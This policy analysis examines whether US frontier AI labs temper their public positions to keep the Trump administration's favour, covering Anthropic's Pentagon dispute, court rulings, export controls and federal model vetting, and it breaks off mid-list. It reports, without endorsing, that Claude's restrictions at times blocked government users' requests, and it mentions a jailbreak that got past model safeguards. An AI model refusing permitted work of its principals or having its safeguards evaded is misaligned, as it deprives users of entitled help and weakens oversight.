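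Microsoft is a counterexample to the stronger forms of the bargain claim. It openly backed GAIN in the same month that its president thanked Lutnick for the discretionary Gulf licenses the company had just received. White House officials considered the bill unnecessary, and it would have reduced Microsoft's need for such approvals. Microsoft risked little by supporting it while Trump himself was undecided.

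The administration's changes of policy provide a better test of whether companies take positions to please it. It restricted the H20 in April 2025, allowed it that summer, approved the H200 in December and tightened other chip controls in November 2026. A company that mainly wanted to please officials should have changed its position with them, but Anthropic opposed sales to China throughout and Nvidia kept defending them, although it moved closer to Congress at the end.

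It is harder to establish whether Anthropic's persistence hurt the company. The Commerce Department put export controls on its models four weeks after the May post, but the stated dispute was over whether a model was safe to deploy, and Anthropic had been making the same case about chips for over a year.

OpenAI's position may soon become easier to interpret. If Trump signs the chip bills, a lab could praise a ban on Blackwell sales without contradicting him. If OpenAI then endorses the ban, its earlier restraint will look more like caution about contradicting Trump. If it still expresses doubts, that would suggest Altman meant what he said in 2025.

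## Anthropic's disputes with the administration and the court rulings

Anthropic suffered much more for refusing two changes to a Pentagon contract than it visibly did for criticizing chip sales. In early 2026 the administration ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and told defense contractors to stop doing business with the company. Of the two courts that have ruled on these sanctions, one found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for its speech, and the other found that the Pentagon had excluded it for rejecting a contract term. This difference matters to the claim of an implicit bargain because keeping quiet protects a lab only if officials punish speech.

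### The contract dispute

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military users allowed many uses that its commercial terms did not, including offensive cyber operations. But the military terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack targets without a person making the decision.

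According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model. Officials did not treat the limits as a security problem. They gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

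In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon demanded access to Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two old ones, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself. From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael emailed each other draft contract language. The emails were polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

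Both sides also argued in public. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit any lawful use. Later that month, Amodei warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" in a long essay, and on February 12 he discussed the subject with the *New York Times*. By then newspapers were covering the negotiations, which annoyed both negotiators.

### The ultimatum and the sanctions

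Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's abilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires, to obtain Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and essential to national security.

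Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47 the next afternoon, President Trump announced on social media that all federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation and that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company.

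Agencies began to comply that day. The personnel office blocked Claude, the housing finance agency stopped using it, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic "per POTUS". Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received it the next day. No other American company had received this designation as of September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

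The written justification for the designation was a four-page memo by Michael dated March 2, three days after Hegseth had announced the decision. Pentagon regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, did so instead. He wrote that the risk had grown during the talks, partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, after the designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

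### The legal test for retaliation

The First Amendment forbids officials from punishing people for protected speech, though it doesn't entitle anyone to a government contract. To prove retaliation, a company has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage "a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing, and that the speech was a substantial motivating factor in the response. The government can still win by showing that it would have done the same thing anyway, not just that it could have.

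Courts give the government more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. In those cases they apply the Pickering test, which weighs the government's interest in running its operations against the speaker's interest in speaking. An agency can therefore sometimes drop a contractor over speech for which it could not fine an ordinary citizen.

Anthropic sued on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the sanctions on March 26 with a preliminary injunction. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* argued that Anthropic benefited because AI safety was a subject of public debate and the company had voiced its disagreement openly. On August 27, Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment, finding that no material fact was in dispute and that the company was entitled to win without a trial.

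She found that the sanctions were unlawful retaliation. Michael's memo and the officials' posts gave Anthropic's public stance as a reason for acting, with Hegseth accusing it of "arrogance". The timing pointed the same way, since officials had mentioned no supply chain risk until the negotiations became public, and they acted the day after Amodei's statement. (They can't have been reacting to his leaked internal message attacking the Pentagon and OpenAI, which the press published only on March 4.)

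Lin also thought officials weren't acting as if they feared sabotage. They kept negotiating, and in April they discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began to deploy. In court, the government dropped its central claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model and disable it. It also conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order to contractors.

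The government argued that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had rejected the contract term without publicity. It pointed out that Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years and was sanctioned only after rejecting the term. Lin answered that Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without complaint. The government also worried that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said, and Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have spared the company from sanctions.

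That last inference seems too strong. Hegseth had tied his threat to a refusal, so accepting by the deadline would probably have averted it. He made the threat two days before Amodei's statement, though the essay, the interview and weeks of press coverage had come earlier. The most likely explanation is that the sanctions would not have happened without Anthropic's refusal, and that its public criticism made them much broader. A department that had simply lost confidence in a supplier would have had no reason to stop the housing finance agency from using Claude, or to forbid contractors from buying it for work unrelated to the military.

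Because of that breadth, Lin held that the government was not acting as a customer and that the Pickering test didn't apply. She added that Anthropic would win under that test too. She also ruled that officials had misused the statute and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand, but she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his powers.

### Whose speech was chilled

Lin wrote in a heading of the order that the sanctions "have chilled speech". The evidence Lin cites under that heading is mainly about fear of what might happen, and it comes from briefs by two outside groups.

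Trade associations for government contractors wrote that their members feared similar treatment without findings or process. They described mostly commercial damage, such as terminated contracts and products that companies had to rebuild without Claude. The other group, 38 employees of major AI companies, warned that the sanctions threatened to "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand how AI might cause a catastrophe. In the passages Lin relies on, neither group identifies a statement that anyone withheld or a policy that any company softened.

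She didn't need such an example, because the legal question is whether a speaker of ordinary firmness would be discouraged from speaking, and a company can prove that even if it kept speaking. The government didn't contest the point, so nobody tested the briefs' account.

The government pointed out to Lin that Anthropic had kept speaking, and she replied that her injunction had restored the company's position. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend a second designation and found that Anthropic had not shown any chilling of its speech during the litigation, MeriTalk reported.

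The briefs supporting Anthropic in court offer limited evidence about whether other labs kept quiet. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists more than a dozen in the D.C. Circuit, including briefs from 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians, but none from another frontier lab in its own name. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed "in their personal capacities", and TechNet, which represents Google, joined a brief with other trade groups.

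Labs that feared the administration might well leave the argument to people whom officials could less easily hurt. But companies often let trade groups file such briefs, and a competitor has little commercial reason to help Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Hegseth had based the March 3 designation on two statutes. Lin reviewed it under one of them, a defense procurement law known as Section 3252. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive authority to review decisions under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On September 25 that court voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's use of the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

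The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority gave these words their ordinary, neutral meanings. "Manipulate" means to arrange or control skillfully, and "deny" means to decline to grant. On that reading, Anthropic does both when it trains Claude to refuse some requests. The judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that its motives were irrelevant.

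They could also cite incidents. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that the operation was the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Lin's order notes that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the sanctions that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

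Anthropic told the appeals judges, as it had told Lin, that it had no way to switch Claude off remotely. The judges replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the military can't use an old version forever. They also didn't require Hegseth to examine each contractor's use of Claude before making a "clean break".

This is a serious security argument. If a military relies on a model whose developer decides what the next version will refuse, the developer has some influence over operations, however openly it acts. A commander needs the system to work and may not care why it fails. But every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's definition they would all seem to pose the same kind of risk. Anthropic differed from the other labs in that it wouldn't agree to the Pentagon's terms.

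Henderson objected on related grounds. She read the statute as covering only deliberate subversion by deceptive means, because it lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On that reading, it does not cover a supplier that openly enforces restrictions in its contract. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking designation. Whitford (2026) reported that she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

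On free speech, the majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its "support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology". The same three judges had already identified the refusal as what prompted the exclusion in an April order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

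### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different measures under different laws. Section 3252 is narrower than the 2018 law because it requires a risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about that definition, but said they did not determine the meaning of the 2018 law.

| Measure | What it did | Position in late 2026 |
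|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive, February 27 | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Lin barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's order to contractors, February 27 | Banned military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Lin struck it down |
| Section 3252 designation, March 3 | Excluded Anthropic from work on national security systems | Lin struck it down |
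| Designation under the 2018 law, March 3 | Excluded Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, including contractors' work on its systems | D.C. Circuit upheld it; Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Anthropic can therefore sell to civilian agencies, and defense contractors can use Claude for work unconnected to the military, but the Pentagon itself still excludes the company.

The findings on speech are harder to reconcile. They differ partly because the D.C. Circuit addressed Anthropic's support for AI regulation, whereas Lin was mainly concerned with its public criticism of the Pentagon during the dispute. But the courts' explanations for the two designations Hegseth signed on the same day also conflict. Lin found that refusing the contract would not by itself have brought the sanctions, while the D.C. Circuit treated the refusal as a sufficient explanation.

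On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also warned that American companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

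The government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit in April. That court put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and the appeal was still pending in October. A later decision could reverse either finding about motive, so other labs can't yet rely on Lin's ruling to protect them.

### The June export controls

On June 12, 2026, while Anthropic was still litigating in both courts, a different department, Commerce, ordered it to deny all foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order followed a report of a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and led to a shutdown of the models. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30.

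There are some grounds for reading the directive as punishment. The administration had already tried to cut Anthropic off from the whole government. In May, the company published its call for stricter chip controls while Trump was in China. Hegseth refused to reconsider the Pentagon's exclusion on June 3, and Anthropic asked Lin for summary judgment on June 10, two days before the directive. The directive is also poorly suited to the problem, since a jailbreak works equally well for Americans and foreigners.

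The timing is weaker evidence than it looks because Anthropic filed papers in one court or the other on June 4, 10 and 18, so almost any date that month would have been close to a filing. Nationality is also central to export law, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Commerce may have used an awkward tool because it had no better way to restrict a model.

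The security reading explains more of what happened. The controls covered two models instead of the whole company, and they followed a specific report about safeguards. Officials lifted them while Anthropic was still suing the government and refusing the Pentagon's terms, so if they wanted to make the company give in or be quiet, they stopped before it did either. When Michael defended export controls in October as a way to discipline labs, his complaint about Anthropic also concerned its conduct.

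But no court has examined the officials' emails about the June directive, as Lin did for the Pentagon's sanctions, so a personal or political motive remains possible. Even if Commerce acted purely for security reasons, other labs saw it restrict a critic's newest products within days and without a hearing. They could reasonably have raised their estimates of the risk of criticizing the administration.

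### What other labs could learn from it

The contract dispute was not itself an implicit bargain, because Hegseth stated his demand, deadline and penalty, and Anthropic refused. He was also asking for a contract term, not a change in what the company told Congress or wrote in its policy submissions. The dispute is useful as evidence for the bargain claim mainly because it showed other companies the consequences of disagreeing.

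If Lin is right, the extra risk of speaking out (p in the earlier model) was high, and refusing the Pentagon privately was safest. She even found it plausible that officials would have quietly made a deal with Anthropic after punishing it in public. If the D.C. Circuit is right, Anthropic would have lost the Pentagon's business even if it had refused quietly. Neither court found that officials punished a lab for asking for AI regulation.

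A cautious company might still keep quiet about regulation because it can't be sure what officials will tolerate. When Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, the government's lawyer declined to answer yes or no.

Anthropic also stood to lose far more than its Pentagon contract, which was worth at most about $100 million a year. The company estimated that the full sanctions would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times as much. The estimate assumed that Anthropic could do no business with federal agencies or defense contractors, and that its revenue from contractors and other Pentagon-related clients would fall by at least half. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about their concerns, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's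 model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Those billions are Anthropic's own projection, which was never tested because Lin suspended the sanctions 27 days after Trump's post. The government later cited reports of Anthropic's growing revenue as evidence that the company had suffered no real stigma, but Lin gave them little weight because they described the period after her injunction. A lab with good lawyers could conclude that the courts will stop the harshest sanctions. It would also have to expect months of litigation, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling shows that a court may defer to the Pentagon on national security.

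Anthropic responded by hiring Republican lobbyists and former Trump officials, which suggests that it wanted better relations with the administration. But it kept both limits on military use and continued to criticize chip sales to China. Because it did not change its positions on these subjects, the hiring was ordinary lobbying.

Anthropic's persistence is a poor guide to how other labs would behave. It told the Pentagon that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded, so it had an unusually strong reason to refuse. A lab with weaker convictions or more military revenue might give way long before an ultimatum. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Some of those suppliers may have had concerns but decided not to mention them.

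## The 2026 move to federal vetting as a test

In mid-2026, after opposing binding safety rules for more than a year, federal officials began to vet new models before release. A lab that follows the executive branch's position should then have started to support oversight, while one that simply dislikes regulation should have resisted it.

Officials changed course only partly, which complicates the test. Agencies began oversight while President Trump kept arguing against it in public. A lab that wanted to please him had reason both to cooperate with the vetting and to avoid asking for laws.

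| 2026 | Executive branch | Labs |
|---|---|---|
| May 21 | Trump postponed an order on voluntary vetting | Anthropic and OpenAI had favored it; Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against it |
| June 2 | Trump signed the order with a shorter review period | – |
| Late June | Officials had OpenAI restrict the launch of GPT-5.6 | Executives and a trade group asked for a formal process |
| July | The White House reportedly took over the choice of early users | The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all proposed new oversight bodies |
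| August | Officials finished a vetting framework but didn't publish it | Three labs had edited a draft |
| September | Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI, then signed a voluntary accord with the companies | Four lab leaders backed slower development |
| November | The National Security Agency (NSA) was holding back cryptography research | Anthropic asked for a law that would let the government block models |

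### The order Trump postponed

On May 21, Trump indefinitely postponed signing an AI executive order while technology executives were traveling to Washington for the signing. He told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). The order would have let companies submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. Officials drafted it after Anthropic built Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company voluntarily limited its release.

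Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the order. David Sacks, who had left his White House job in March, called Trump to object, as did Musk and Zuckerberg. Sacks had attended official briefings on the order that week and reportedly indicated he wouldn't oppose it. According to Politico, he then told Trump that voluntary vetting would work like a licensing system and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory.

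In this case the companies influenced the White House. The heads of two frontier labs helped stop a policy that several departments had spent weeks negotiating, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that labs are too frightened to object. But the labs also disagreed among themselves, and the two that supported the order did not get it. Chief executives who can phone the president don't have to guess what he will tolerate, so the implicit bargain may apply better to labs without such access.

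Their success lasted twelve days. On June 2, Trump signed an order nearly identical to a leaked May draft, according to Pompilio (2026) in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR identified two notable differences: the final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30 and added the commerce secretary to the consultations. Some in the industry had wanted a 14-day review.

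The support from Anthropic and OpenAI in May is weak evidence that they moved before the president did, because officials had briefed the leading companies on the draft. Both labs could have been following the officials who wrote it.

### Voluntary review in practice

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) has the NSA's director use classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". If they do, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and officials choose together. The order sets no limit on how long the public has to wait after that.

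In late June, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 government-approved partners. According to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), no American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list before. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had put export controls on Anthropic's models after Amazon's chief executive raised security concerns with the treasury secretary, so a company had influenced that decision too.

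The industry responded by asking for rules. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group representing leading AI companies, wanted a formal process instead of "a one-off license". Executives at frontier labs told Politico that the improvised approach was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed, and one called it "a de facto European-style licensing regime".

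A company can reasonably prefer a strict rule to an unpredictable one. Suppose one review always takes 30 days, while another has an 80% chance of causing no delay and a 20% chance of taking 150 days. The average delay is 30 days in both cases, but only the first review lets a lab schedule its launch, sales contracts and use of computing power. The second also gives officials more leverage, as other unclear criteria do.

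After negotiations, OpenAI announced a wide release in July. Sam Altman told CNBC that it had been "a very productive process", while the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*.

The gap between Altman's praise and the anonymous complaints is some of the better evidence for the bargain claim in this period. Named executives were polite about the process while unnamed ones criticized it, and industry representatives were describing fear of retaliation at the time. But Altman spoke after getting his release, and the unnamed executives may work for other companies. Some critics also spoke on the record. Dean Ball, about to join OpenAI, thought officials were "likely overreacting" to legitimate concerns, and Fortune quoted Microsoft's Brad Smith in July as calling Washington's policy "regulation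 without transparent or complete rules".

That month the White House also began deciding which organizations could use the most capable models early, according to CNBC's sources. Anthropic had chosen the members of its Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies access to Mythos, and OpenAI had run a similar program, Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both lists now needed government approval, although the White House called participation voluntary.

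Officials had treated the two labs differently at first. By May the White House had blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, according to Kahn. It applied less scrutiny to OpenAI's program for GPT-5.5, a model that OpenAI and British government testers found almost as capable. Anthropic was suing the administration at the time, so a lab could have read this as a penalty. But Mythos was also the first model of its kind and had alarmed officials more. By July officials were controlling both companies' access lists, which a grudge against Anthropic doesn't explain.

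### A framework that only insiders had seen

The administration announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework for voluntary vetting, but didn't disclose its contents or when companies would start using it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and sent edits in late July, according to Gioino (2026), *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*.

Before officials met the companies on August 4, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats asked the administration which standards it used to judge a model a security risk, what legal authority it had for the export-control orders, which agencies made the decisions, and what recourse companies had. A lab would need the same answers to know whether criticizing officials could delay its next launch.

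The senators also warned that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought the high prices of American models mattered more, though he agreed that the administration's approach had "a chilling effect on the industry".

The labs had asked for a formal process and then helped edit a secret one. This is at least as consistent with regulatory capture as with fear. It could also be ordinary consultation. A framework for testing dangerous hacking abilities may contain details that officials can't safely publish, which would explain the secrecy.

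### Three proposals for a regulator

By July the heads of the three leading labs had each published a plan for overseeing frontier AI, all within five weeks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares them:

| Author | Existing body it resembles | Who would decide | How binding it would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft | A federal agency | Could block a release from the first day |
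| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers | A standards body that the industry funds and the government oversees | Voluntary reviews at first, which could become mandatory |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | International Atomic Energy Agency | An international forum led by the United States | Would use access to models and markets to secure compliance |

All three went further than their companies had in 2025. On the scale suggested earlier for coding policy positions, Anthropic moved from 2 (mandatory publication of safety information) to 4 (government approval before release). Google had been at 1 (voluntary measures), and its new plan would start there but could rise to 3 or 4. Altman's plan is harder to score because the scale covers federal measures, but it calls for a body that certifies companies, which goes well beyond the voluntary partnership OpenAI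 had requested the year before.

The labs published these plans in the same weeks that officials were restricting their models, which fits the idea that they were following the executive, but the content of the plans fits it less well. In May, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had suggested licensing models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked him on social media. The administration was still publicly rejecting "an FDA for AI" when Amodei asked for something very similar. Hassabis's plan was much closer to what the June order already did.

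Altman's plan may not have been a response to the order. Axios links to a preview of the plan from April, before Trump had postponed or signed the order.

Amodei made the most defiant proposal, and officials had punished his company the most. This partly fits the earlier model, in which a lab that has already lost the government's favor risks less by speaking. But Anthropic still needed officials' cooperation to release its next models, and it had wanted more federal testing than its competitors did since at least 2025, so its convictions probably explain the proposal better than its having less to lose.

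### The call to slow down and the antitrust waiver

On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day.

Two days later Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy". The Associated Press report *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (ABC News, 2026) described him as leading the opposition to the executives, while Vice President JD Vance also urged caution. The labs were publicly asking for more oversight than the president wanted, even though each depended on his officials to release its next model. This is the clearest evidence from 2026 that labs don't simply repeat what the executive branch wants to hear.

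Musk's agreement is particularly hard to explain that way, because he twice moved in the opposite direction from the president. In May, he lobbied against voluntary vetting when the administration was about to introduce it. In September, he supported a slowdown when Trump opposed one.

Amodei also asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). He wanted the waiver because antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and an agreement to improve models more slowly could break that rule. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but didn't need to wait for an exemption.

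A waiver is another benefit that only the government can give, and labs that coordinated under one would be exposed if officials withdrew it. Granting Amodei's request would therefore have made Anthropic more dependent on goodwill. He made the request in an essay that annoyed the president, which suggests he didn't think that favors depend on silence.

The legal risk was real. On September 18, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies, arguing that a coordinated slowdown would give them less for their money. A promise from the Justice Department not to prosecute wouldn't stop private plaintiffs, so full protection would probably require an act of Congress. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse.

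The labs signed the voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, but it didn't quiet their executives. In late October, the headline of Curi (2026) summed up Washington's message to AI executives as "please shut up". The article reported that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders, who were becoming a political liability.

On November 30 they spoke out again within hours of each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), these included mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested that the government should be able to block a model's training or release.

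Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control. Neither position, as reported, is as specific as Amodei's about what Washington should do. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), which compared five companies' positions earlier that month, described "a variety of proposals without clear rules". A company that wanted to look responsible without provoking the president would choose vague or international language, but so would one that believed the problem needs an international solution.

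By late November the labs may also have been responding to a shift in power toward Congress. Democrats had just won the House, so a company that expected a federal law had more reason to help shape it. That shift can't explain what the labs did in September, when Republicans controlled both chambers and House Speaker Mike Johnson was mostly deferring to the White House on AI.

### Danger, predictability and smaller rivals

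The labs' wish for predictable rules explains what they asked for in June, but not what they asked for in September. A company that mainly wanted predictability would ask for a short review with a fixed deadline, and would have no reason to want slower development or an agency that can forbid it to train a model.

The increased danger of the models explains the labs' later statements better, because the labs also did things that cost them money. Anthropic limited Mythos before Trump's order. It later delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule, as Amodei confirmed in November. OpenAI rated its Astra model "critical" for cybersecurity in September and initially limited its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers. Both companies were preparing to go public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers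 ahead of IPOs* (2026), so they had a reason to get their best products to customers quickly.

OpenAI's decision to limit Astra is weaker evidence than Anthropic's initial decision to hold back Mythos. OpenAI had just been through the restricted launch of GPT-5.6, so it may have acted partly to avoid another dispute with officials. Anthropic had no such experience when it made its decision.

The danger posed by Mythos also complicates the original test, because it led officials to draft the May order and led labs to take vetting more seriously. The government and the labs could therefore have both changed course without either following the other. The events of September are more informative because the labs and the president then went in different directions.

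Sacks explains it differently, calling Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" because compliance costs are largely fixed and big labs can absorb them. A hypothetical compliance program that costs $100 million a year would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion and half the revenue of a startup that earns $200 million. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to go public.

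This objection has some merit, and nothing in the labs' statements can rule it out. But in July all three plans targeted a small class of frontier models that few startups could afford to train. Sacks worries about the many small custom models that businesses use, which a law would affect only if it extended well beyond frontier models. Some safety advocates do want rules for smaller models, especially downloadable ones whose users can remove the safeguards.

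Self-interest also explains Anthropic's support for a slowdown better than it explains its competitors' support. xAI, Google and OpenAI all backed the idea within hours, even though a lab that is behind doesn't obviously gain when everyone slows down, unless it expects to catch up in the meantime.

### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked them to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal it. The dispute looks at first like labs defying a security agency.

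On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that did not announce a pause. The companies endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. However, they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

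Two days later, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that all three labs had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had stopped in November, according to The Jerusalem Post's account of the Reuters story, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. VandeHei had found it unclear whether every lab complied. If Reuters' sources are right, Anthropic and OpenAI complied with the NSA's request while publicly backing an argument against it.

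The NSA's request was explicit, so this isn't an implicit bargain either. Altman also defended the government's role openly, telling a podcast that encryption was "a little bit of special case". The companies acknowledged consulting officials closely about what to disclose and when. They had good reason to keep some details secret, since these could help attackers.

Their silence about vetting in general is harder to justify on those grounds. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. The labs presumably knew this when they asked Congress to consider new powers to block models. Secrecy rules may have prevented them from mentioning it, but legislators had to debate a licensing system without knowing how much of one already existed.

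The NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive cryptography work and demand a first look at any significant findings. Reuters couldn't determine whether these would be formal requirements. Officials grant clearances to individuals and can revoke them, so the researchers who know most about cryptographic weaknesses would have their own reasons to stay on good terms with the government.

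## What insiders say, and what companies spend on politics

Dario Amodei has described the supposed exchange more directly than anyone else who runs a frontier lab. In October 2025, four months before the Pentagon sanctioned Anthropic, he told Fortune that agreeing with everything officials wanted "could benefit us in business in some way", but that the company would speak up when it disagreed (Kahn, 2026, *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government*).

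The remark is a guess about what would happen. Amodei didn't mention any approval he had lost or been offered. The remark also flattered Anthropic, which attracts staff and customers partly through its reputation for independence. In the same interview he claimed to have "lots of friends in the Trump administration", so he wasn't describing a government that punished all disagreement.

### The leaked message and the apology

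Amodei was blunter in private. On February 27, 2026, within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic, he sent a 1,600-word message to more than 2,000 employees. The Information published it on March 4. In the passages that appear in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, he gave five reasons why the administration disliked the company:

- It hadn't donated to Trump, while OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman, had "donated a lot".
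- It hadn't given Trump "dictator-style praise", as he accused Sam Altman of doing.
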